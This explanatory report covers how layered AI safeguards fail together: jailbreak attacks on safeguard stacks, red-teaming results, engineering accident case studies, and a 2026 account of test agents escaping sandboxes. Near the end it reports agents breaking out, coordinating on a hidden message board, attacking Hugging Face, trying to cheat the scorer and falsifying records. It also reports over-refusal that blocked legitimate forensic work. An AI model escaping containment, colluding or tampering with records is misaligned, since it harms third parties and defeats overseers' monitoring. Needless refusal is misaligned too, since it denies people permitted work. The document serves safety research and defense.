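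The grading added some uncertainty. The grader changed its verdict about 5 percent of the time when it judged the same answer again. One of the researchers also labeled 618 mostly difficult answers by hand and found more harmful answers than the grader had. Using the hand labels didn't change the conclusion about pairs.

### Layers that change nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed then gave all seven safeguards the same 800 prompts, which the searches had produced. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, the token statistic blocked 7 and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. The classifier blocked 786.

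The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe always failed together, giving them a correlation of 1.0, but only because neither layer did anything. Each also had a correlation of 1.0 with the unprotected model. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in any such test, because without it testers can't tell two layers with the same blind spot from two layers that never act.

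Counting blocked prompts can also make a layer look better than it is. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but almost as many harmful answers got through as with no safeguard, because the model would have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway. Testing only with ordinary harmful requests would have made the same kind of probe look strong on Vicuna, where it blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their original wording but none of the 300 prompts from the search attack.

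### Attacking the whole stack

A developer who has tested each layer of safeguards separately can estimate their combined strength by counting the requests that succeeded against every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared that estimate with the results of attacking all the layers running together.

| Stack | Estimate from separate tests | Assembled stack | Best single layer | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
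| Vicuna, all seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 74% |
| Vicuna, six layers without the classifier | 47% | 57% | 65% | 74% |
| Llama-2, six layers without the classifier | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 15% |

*Share of search attacks that succeeded.*

With all seven layers, the figures were too small and too close together to show whether the estimate was accurate. Without the classifier, the estimate was too optimistic on both models. On Vicuna, the remaining six layers together did better than the best one alone, but by less than half the margin estimated from the separate tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed also combined layers into four pairs on Vicuna, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

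They attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but randomness in the attack could explain much of it, at least for the pairs. Two separate runs of the attack against the unprotected model each succeed 74 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.62. By the formula for two layers, both runs succeed on the same request about 67 percent of the time. A developer who tested two useless layers separately would therefore conclude that together they cut the attack success rate from 74 to 67 percent. For two pairs of nearly useless layers, the estimates were 65 and 67 percent, while the assembled pairs let through 72 and 75 percent of attacks.

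Stacking also made the system refuse more harmless requests. When the seven layers were tested separately on 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, 60 were refused by at least one layer. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone, probably because the refusal prompt and the scrambling vote both change how the model answers and so affect each other. On 400 other harmless requests from a benchmark for excessive refusals, the stack refused 99.5 percent and the unprotected model refused 16 percent.

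No company would deploy that stack, and a developer could remove the layers that only add refusals. The exact figures may not apply to large modern models or multi-turn conversations, which Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test. But the experiment is a good reason to measure both attacks and refusals on the assembled system, since separate tests produced wrong results for both.

### Developers' results on deployed safeguards

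Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on a real system, its Constitutional Classifiers. It trains these safety classifiers on examples generated from written rules about which content to allow. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses, but it refused too many harmless requests. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the prototype's successor reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, while increasing refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. In a public contest with rewards for breaking it, participants found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many dangerous requests.

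*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later designs. Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
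|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Activation probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the last design as ready for production. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it, and the one vulnerability took 30 hours to find. None of them found a strategy that answered all eight questions in that much detail, so the successful attack must have answered six or seven.

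The drop in computation is large and clear, but there is less evidence that the safeguards became stronger. If the last design were only as strong as the first, red-teamers would be expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. If it were only as strong as the third design, they would find one or none about half the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, although people learn from their failures. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards as testing went on.

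The results also depended on who did the testing. Nobody in the reward program found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The refusal rate of 0.05 percent, or one exchange in 2,000, isn't comparable with the 83 percent in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment. Anthropic measured its rate on live traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed chose harmless requests that were easy to mistake for harmful ones. A biologist who regularly asks about pathogens might be refused much more often than average.

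### Hours of expert effort

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also measures how long experts need to defeat a system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. In one comparison, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's protections against biological misuse, but more than 7 hours for another released six months later.

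Strength varied greatly between companies and between types of harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of UK AISI (Davies, 2025), gave times of about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI also found that some requests within a protected category needed no jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and UK AISI thinks the main factor is how much effort a company puts into its defenses.

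Expert hours have an advantage over success rates because they measure the effort required of an attacker who can adapt to the whole stack. But the hours depend on who is attacking and on what is already public. The 10-minute result came from a known vulnerability, so it measures how long the expert took to find and apply someone else's discovery. The 7-hour result required a new jailbreak, which the next attacker could reuse in minutes if someone published it. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer, and adds that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

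Automation may reduce the hours needed to break safeguards. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Researchers have also defeated whole safeguard pipelines with attacks that break one stage after another.

### What does a test without failures prove?

Finding no failures doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, testers can set this chance to 5 percent:

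(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a safeguard fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, which equals 0.05 when pn is −ln 0.05, or about 3. Testers who see no failures in n trials can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's complete stack on Llama-2 stopped all 300 attempts, so by this rule its failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. They describe the result as no successful attack found within their search budget, "not as a measured zero". Even 1 percent may be too low a limit, because the 300 attempts were three runs on the same 100 requests. If the runs always gave the same result, there were effectively only 100 trials, and the limit would be 3 percent.

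The rule of three applies only to trials like those in the test. If 100 red-teamers each spend a week on a system and all fail, up to about 3 percent of similar people with a week might still succeed, or about 30 in 1,000. The test doesn't put an upper limit on the success rate of attackers with more time, better tools or a different idea.

A test that finds no joint failures is weak evidence that two layers fail independently. Suppose each layer fails on one prompt in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both layers would fail on one prompt in a million. Testers send 100,000 prompts through both layers and see no joint failures. This rules out complete overlap, which would have produced about 100. But the joint failure rate could still be 3 in 100,000, 30 times the rate expected under independence.

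### Why independence can't be checked at very low failure rates

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1991) applied this reasoning to software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They considered a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure.

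Supporters of N-version programming hoped to avoid lengthy testing of the whole system by testing each program to a modest level and then assuming that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli object that this assumes what testers need to prove. A system that takes a majority vote of three programs fails whenever two of them fail together, so each pair's joint failure rate must be below the target for the whole system. Testing whether it is takes about as long as testing the system itself.

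Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, testers who ran them for 100 years would still have about a 92 percent chance of seeing no joint failure, and might conclude that the programs were independent. Experiments can therefore show that programs are not independent when they fail often enough, as Knight and Leveson did, but can't show that they are independent at the failure rates that matter for safety-critical systems.

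Butler and Finelli think a better model of shared failures would not avoid the need for so much testing, because engineers would have to confirm that the model holds at very low failure rates. That would take even more testing than confirming the reliability of one system. Their argument concerns statistical testing, so it does not rule out other kinds of evidence, such as mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

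AI safeguards are in some ways easier to test, because developers can run trials much faster and current safeguards fail often enough for testers to observe the failures. Testers can readily check a claim that a stack of safeguards stops 99 percent of a defined set of attacks.

A claim that a set of safeguards lets through only one attack in a million is much harder to support than a weaker claim, because it requires many more test prompts, and those prompts must also represent what attackers will try. A developer can generate a million prompts by rewording 100 requests, but the results will depend heavily on those 100 requests.

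## How can AI safeguards be made to fail differently?

To strengthen a safeguard stack, a developer needs a new layer that stops attacks the existing layers miss. The best measure of a candidate layer is therefore its miss rate on those attacks, because the candidate with the lowest miss rate on attacks in general may not add the most protection.

Suppose layer A misses 10 percent of attacks, and the developer can add either B or C.

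| | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed overall | 5% | 30% |
| Share of A's misses that the candidate also misses | 40% | 30% |
| Attacks that get past both A and the candidate | 4% | 3% |

Layer C is a better addition to layer A than layer B is, although C is much weaker on its own. Out of 1,000 attacks, A misses 100. B misses only 50, but 40 of those are among the 100 that A misses. C misses 300, but only 30 of those are among the 100 that A misses.

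This comparison assumes that A stays. If B and C fail independently, they would let through only 1.5 percent of attacks without A (0.05 × 0.30), so a team that can still replace its first layer should compare whole combinations. The comparison also takes a lot of testing, because only the attacks that A misses count. Testers need about 350 of those misses, or about 3,500 attacks in total, to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 40 percent miss rate from a 30 percent one.

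### Diversity scores are a poor guide

For decades, researchers who combine classifiers have tried scoring how different the classifiers are and picking the most diverse set, with disappointing results. The same method would be an easier way to choose safeguard layers, but those results are a reason to doubt it.

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures of diversity. In simulated teams whose members were about equally accurate and about equally related to one another, all ten closely tracked how much a majority vote improved on the best member. Across 14,700 teams of three classifiers trained on real breast cancer data, the strongest rank correlation between any measure and this improvement was only 0.38.

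A diversity score can mislead. In one of their examples, two members of a team are always right and the third is always wrong, while in another team one member is always right and two are always wrong. A statistic based on how evenly the members split gives both teams the highest possible score, but a majority vote is always right in the first team and always wrong in the second. In their experiments with larger teams, two statistics that focus on shared mistakes generally tracked majority-vote accuracy best.

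Language models show a similar pattern. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) formed every possible group of two, three or four from 30 models and had each group vote on exam questions. In every group, other members correctly answered some questions that the best member missed, yet voting beat the best member in only about 10 percent of groups of three. One diversity score ranked the groups almost exactly by how inaccurate their members were. After Kim accounted for accuracy, the most stable finding was that groups whose members shared more errors gained less from voting, though the effect was modest.

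In most safeguard stacks, any one layer can block a request, so the stack fails when every layer misses the same input. Comparing layers in pairs can underestimate how often that happens. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 difficult mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1 percent. The paper is a single-author preprint and concerns questions with known answers rather than attacks on safeguards, but it supports counting the failures that all layers share instead of relying on a diversity score.

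### Where can the difference come from?

**Other training data and developers.** The simplest step is to get the second layer from another company. Ghanem warns that this usually changes the safety training and sometimes the model family, but leaves both layers trained on much of the same public text. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, most jailbreaks that reliably defeated one model also reliably defeated models with a different base and different training text.

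A different model also has to be good at the job. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) found that in panels of models monitoring another model's work, a member's skill mattered more than its lineage (the family of models it comes from). This is a single preprint covering one kind of task and open models of moderate size. When Chen compared groups of equal quality, a mixed group did better than several answers from one model. Using different models therefore seems most useful when the layers have similar skill.

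Two layers can also differ in what they read. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe that reads a model's internal activations with classifiers that read the text, using about 7,000 conversations from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. The probe and one text classifier together missed fewer attacks than two text classifiers together, even though the two text classifiers cost more to run. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other.

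The probe and the text classifiers were trained on similar data, so using a different signal helped even without different training examples. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the same conversations they used for the comparison, which may inflate the results, though equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't show how well the pair would work against someone trying to defeat both.

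*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports a similar difference between detectors of cyberattack requests.

| | Activation probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks within very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Harmless requests resembling attacks, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

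*Figures from Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini (2026), for the probe that its researchers selected for further tests.*

Neither detector is better than the other at everything, and no other detector in the study was best at everything. Littlewood and Strigini's tailored diversity favors this kind of pair, but a developer would still need to check whether the two miss the same requests within each category.

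Giving one safeguard more information than the others can help it catch what they miss. An answer that looks harmless alone may be clearly dangerous when read with the question that prompted it. In Anthropic's tests, red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities less often in a classifier that read the question and answer together than in separate classifiers for each. If the two designs were equally strong, a result at least this good would occur by chance about one time in five, so the improvement is plausible but not firmly established.

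Safeguards can also be made to fail differently by having some of them examine account history or sequences of actions. Suppose an agent reads a customer database, compresses a file and then opens an outside connection. Each step may be part of its normal work, but together they could be a theft. A classifier that examines one step at a time cannot recognize the theft, however accurate it is. This argument is based on the information available to each layer, so a developer would have to measure how much the extra information helps.

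**Fixed rules and permissions.** A rule that blocks an agent's access to live data works whether or not any model recognizes the danger, and an attacker can't override it by persuasion. In 2025 an agent on a coding platform deleted a live database despite instructions not to make changes. The company responded by automatically separating development from live data, improving its recovery tools and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

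Ghanem prefers checks that don't learn from data wherever they exist, but says their coverage is limited. For example, a permission cannot stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its job. Rules can also be too weak to make much difference, as the model-free filter was in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment.

Human reviewers learned from different experiences than a model did, so they may make different mistakes, but the way a company organizes their work can remove this difference. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. He cites Buçinca and colleagues, who found that designs of this kind reduce over-reliance on a machine's answers, and Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that even experts stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. To keep reviewers alert, a company can mix cases with known faults into their work and track how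 many they catch. If a reviewer never overrules a machine that is known to make mistakes, the reviewer is probably not checking its answers.

**Separate teams and policies.** If one team writes the policy behind the model's refusals and another writes the policy behind the classifiers, a threat that one policy omits may still appear in the other. Separate teams can also have different managers and deadlines. But Knight and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes without talking to one another, and two policy teams may consult the same experts and overlook the same threat. Littlewood and Miller's model is a reason to require the teams to work differently. One could start from past incidents and the other from the steps an attacker would have to complete. If the two policies conflict, users would be refused whenever a request violated either one.

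### How should a system combine the verdicts?

The same layers can give very different protection depending on how the system combines their verdicts. The table uses three hypothetical independent layers that each miss 10 percent of attacks and wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless requests.

| Rule | Attacks that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 10% | 1% |
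| Block if any layer flags the request | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Block if at least two layers flag it | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Block only if all three flag it | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Blocking whenever any layer flags a problem catches the most attacks, so it suits severe, irreversible harms. A majority vote among three layers greatly reduces false alarms, but an attacker needs to defeat only two of them. Shared mistakes also weaken voting, as they did for the coding agents in the experiment by Ron and colleagues.

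False alarms add up when any layer can block. If five independent layers each wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless requests, together they block

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9 percent.

If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the stack blocks about 490 harmless requests for every dangerous one it faces. Overlap reduces that number, and if all five layers flagged the same harmless requests, the stack would block only 1 percent of them. Correlation therefore reduces false alarms, though it also makes the stack worse at catching attacks. Layers can also interact, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused harmless requests that no layer refused on its own.

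For the total false alarm rate to stay near 0.1 percent, each of the five layers can have a rate of only about 0.02 percent. Developers usually lower a classifier's rate by making it less sensitive, so it also misses more attacks. Adding a fifth layer can therefore weaken the other four, so a fair test compares stacks with the same total false alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues did this by setting each classifier or combination to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of conversations.

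The right balance between false alarms and missed attacks depends on the harm. In setting thresholds, the Gemini probe study gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as much weight as the rate of missed attacks, but gave false alarms on harmless security questions less than half as much weight as misses. A developer guarding against biological weapons might choose very different weights.

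Another compromise is to send exchanges flagged by the first layer to a second check that uses more compute, rather than refusing them immediately. In Anthropic's latest design, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic and the system refused 0.05 percent, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 escalated exchanges. The second stage also averages its own score with the probe's.

The Gemini study tested a different arrangement, in which the probe classifies the cases it is confident about and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. The best combination was more accurate than the language model alone, and passing on more cases than in that combination made the results worse. The language model, though more expensive to run, was evidently not more accurate than the probe on every case, but the uncertainty in these results was large.

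### Cost, delay and complexity

A different kind of layer doesn't have to use much compute. In Anthropic's earlier two-stage system, the small classifier that screened everything accounted for about 77 percent of the compute. A probe adds almost none, because it reuses numbers the protected model has already computed.

Three checks that each take a fifth of a second add three-fifths of a second of delay if they run in sequence, but only a fifth if they run at the same time. Human review may take hours, so it suits account bans and irreversible actions better than ordinary conversations. Ghanem proposes that a responsible person decide in advance which reversible actions a system may take immediately, and that all other actions wait for approval.

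Every added layer also needs its own thresholds, updates and staff. If several layers receive updates through the same channel, a single faulty update can disable them all, which would undo much of the benefit of making them different.

### Auditing a stack for shared causes

Ghanem proposes ways to measure independence between AI systems that build and check software, but has not tested them in an experiment. Together with the lessons of Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, they suggest a procedure that a safeguards team could follow:

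1. List every layer and what it can do without the others, such as block a request, stop an action or suspend an account. Count two stages as one layer if the second sees only what the first passes on.
2. For each pair of layers, write down what they share. Ghanem lists training data, model family, safety training and supplier, tools and instructions, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Add servers, staff and release deadlines.
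3. Test for sharing that documents don't reveal. For example, plant harmless marker texts in public sources and see which models learn them. Ask the people responsible for preventing the harm to look for threats that the written policy omits.
4. Collect dangerous requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Get some from people who had no part in writing the policy or the training data. Keep the collection secret and replace it regularly, because an attacker who learns its contents can prepare for it.
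5. Run every request through every layer and through the unprotected model, and record each result separately. Then calculate what would get through without each layer. If 20 of 1,000 attacks get past all five layers and 21 get past the other four, the fifth layer adds almost nothing.
6. Repeat the calculation for each kind of harm and attack, since two layers may fail independently on one kind and together on another.
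7. Have testers attack the assembled stack and adapt to what they find. Add the attacks that succeed to the collection.
8. Before seeing the results, name a person to decide how much shared failure is acceptable. If the stack exceeds that limit, remove the shared cause or replace one of the layers, using the miss rate on what the others let through to choose the replacement.
9. Measure again whenever the team changes a model, a supplier or a policy, because any of these changes can make two layers fail together that previously did not.

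## What happened when several barriers failed at once in automated systems?

After an accident, investigators can work out which safety layers a system had, what condition each was in, and whether one decision had weakened several of them. Official investigators have done this for a rocket, a self-driving car and an airliner. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of tests in which their agents broke into other organizations' computers.

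### Two guidance units with one fault

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began, broke up and exploded. The European and French space agencies appointed the independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, which reported its findings in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

Ariane 5 carried two units that measured its position and motion, one to guide the flight and the other as a backup. Both had identical hardware and software. A routine inherited from Ariane 4 kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, although its results were useful only before lift-off. It converted a value related to horizontal speed into a format that holds numbers only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit.

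The software in each unit shut the unit down in response to the error. The backup stopped first, and the active unit stopped less than a tenth of a second later. The main computer then processed the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The beta factor for this fault was 1, so the backup added no protection.

Engineers had earlier chances to catch the error. They had found seven conversions that could fail this way and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to save computing capacity, believing those values could not grow too large. The specification for the units did not include Ariane 5's flight path, so nobody checked that belief against it or tested the units with it. In simulations of the whole rocket, engineers replaced the real units with a software model. One assumption, that equipment proven on Ariane 4 would work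 on Ariane 5, had weakened the code, the specification and the tests.

Shutting a unit down makes sense after a random hardware breakdown, because the backup probably still works, but after a design fault the same response disables both units. The board criticized this "bias towards the mitigation of random failure" and recommended that such equipment keep sending its best estimates. The self-destruct system, which did not depend on the guidance units, worked as intended.

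### A test car that relied on one operator

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo fitted with the company's own automated driving system, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The table lists the safety layers described in the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and in press accounts of it.

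| Layer | State at the time of the crash |
|---|---|
| Uber's detection software | Tracked Herzberg for 5.6 seconds but never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path |
| Uber's emergency braking | Off, because developers wanted to prevent erratic maneuvers |
| Volvo's automatic emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's system drove the car |
| Operator behind the wheel | Looking down toward her phone |
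| Second operator | Absent, because Uber had cut the crew to one |
| Uber's safety management | No separate safety division or formal safety plan |
| Oversight by the state of Arizona | Insufficient, in the NTSB's judgment |

The software classified Herzberg as several different objects in turn. According to *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash, each change reset the tracking, so the software did not recognize that she was moving into the car's path. About 1.2 seconds before impact, with the car traveling at 40 miles per hour, it determined that a collision was coming, but the car did not brake hard. One second later, the system alerted the operator to a gradual slowdown. That left her about 0.2 seconds before impact, during which the car traveled another 12 feet.

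According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said it switched off Volvo's braking because Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and Uber could not yet build its own system on top of Volvo's. Two systems that can both brake may interfere with each other, which is a drawback of adding layers. But Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash for the investigators with its own braking active. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

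With both automatic brakes off, Uber relied on the operator to catch whatever its software missed. Then, less than five months before the crash, it removed the second person in the car, who might have noticed that the operator was not watching the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, kept two people in each test car.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. In Reason's terms, the distraction was the active failure, and earlier decisions had removed the layers that could have compensated for it. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognized Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. That is weak evidence of general improvement,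 because Uber's engineers already knew which case the software had to handle.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed after takeoff, one from Jakarta in October 2018 and the other from Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave false readings. Software called MCAS, which Boeing had added to the plane, reacted to these readings by moving part of the tail to push the nose down repeatedly.

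Several layers should have kept one bad sensor from causing a crash:

- **A second sensor.** The plane had one on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.
- **A warning.** Boeing had intended every plane to alert the pilots when the two sensors disagreed. On most planes the alert did not work, because the software had tied it to an optional display.
- **The pilots.** Boeing expected them to treat a malfunction as a familiar fault in the tail controls and correct it within seconds. Before the first crash, it had not described MCAS in their manuals.
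- **The regulator.** The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

The false readings also made the pilots' job harder by setting off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with conflicting speed and altitude alerts. In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing's simulator tests had covered pilots' reactions to MCAS moving the tail, but not the other alerts that a failed sensor would trigger at the same time. Boeing needed to know how likely pilots were to fail after a sensor had failed, but it had measured something closer to their performance on an otherwise normal flight.

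Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic partly because it expected pilots to correct it, and that rating made it easier to justify using one sensor.

Pilots did prevent an accident once, the day before the Jakarta crash, when the same plane had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot was riding in the cockpit, and the crew cut power to the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. Their written report left out important details, and mechanics cleared the plane to fly again. After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond, and airlines kept flying the model. The crew in Ethiopia also cut power to the motor, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand.

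### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents running on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had no direct internet access. Agents still got onto the internet and, between July 11 and 13, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

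OpenAI's technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe the state of each layer.

| Layer | State during the tests |
|---|---|
| Classifiers, standing safety instructions and automatic review of risky actions | Off, so that the tests would measure the models' full ability |
| The models' own behavior | Hundreds of agents went beyond their task, while some refused |
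| Separation between agents | Failed through a service that all the agents shared |
| Limits on internet access | Failed through the same service |
| Sandbox around each agent | Failed for at least two agents, which took control of the machine beneath it |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | In use elsewhere at OpenAI, but not on these tests |
| Security alerts | Went off on June 27 and July 5, before the attack, and on July 19, after it |
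| Escalation by staff | A team saw unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the July alert did not grasp their significance |

The shared service supplied software packages that agents needed. It had internet access, and all the agents could reach it. Agents used it to leave messages for one another, and they also exploited previously unknown flaws to make it fetch outside material. Two layers that looked separate therefore shared one component, much as products from different vendors shared Log4j.

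OpenAI considered the sandbox secure enough to run the tests with the other safeguards off. Some had to be off, because a classifier that blocks attacks would prevent testers from learning whether the model can carry them out. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff need not change the test results, so OpenAI could have kept it on. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

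The research model had trained in May and June, when agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet through the shared service. In some training tasks, agents earned rewards for getting around the limits of their environment. OpenAI found that such attempts, along with the more serious unauthorized messages, increased during one of the training runs behind the model. It thinks this experience probably made the idea of a message board more obvious during the tests. If so, a gap in containment also weakened the model's own restraint, and closing the gap in July did not undo the training.

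The tests encouraged agents to look for a way out. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these (22 percent of the total) made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many already had the answer they needed but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

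*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly took part, even though they recognized that the attack was outside their task.

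The agents ran on only two models, both from OpenAI, and they influenced one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another posted "GO" on the board. Others refused to take part, but this did not stop the rest. Even if 99 percent of the 533 agents had refused, about five would still have joined. The board also let agents keep and share partial progress, which makes layers of defense much easier to defeat one at a time.

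On June 27 a security tool detected suspicious activity, and responders traced it to OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. The staff on call advised that the tests did not need to stop. On July 5, after agents had overloaded the shared service, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes, and OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were on the internet again by July 8. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

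OpenAI has since changed the default response to its most severe alerts. Responders must now pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also adding two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the wider computer cluster.

OpenAI reports that its usual ChatGPT setup can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests by a factor of more than 100, and that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the attack records it examined. Both results support keeping more safeguards on, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and did these checks after the event. It also improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days, but their agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, and OpenAI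 could remove non-public information from their report.

The two investigations also seem to differ on how far agents succeeded in altering records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some recorded actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, mostly in small tests of the technique. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. These statements may concern different records. Either way, a monitor that relies on records an agent can alter is not independent of the agent.

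### Safeguards that blocked the investigators

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off the agents' access on July 13, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover its own role. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort security signals. The detection came late, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the company saw individual signals but did not raise the severity of its alerts, so nobody connected them while the attack was under way.

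To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading models run by outside companies, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material included real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a freely available model it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours. It says this work would usually take days.

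The safeguards blocked legitimate requests because they could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. The attacking agents had no such restrictions because OpenAI had switched them off for testing. A company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply for the broader access that OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted defenders. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, which also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house.

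### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

The attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The incidents involved six runs, the earliest from April.

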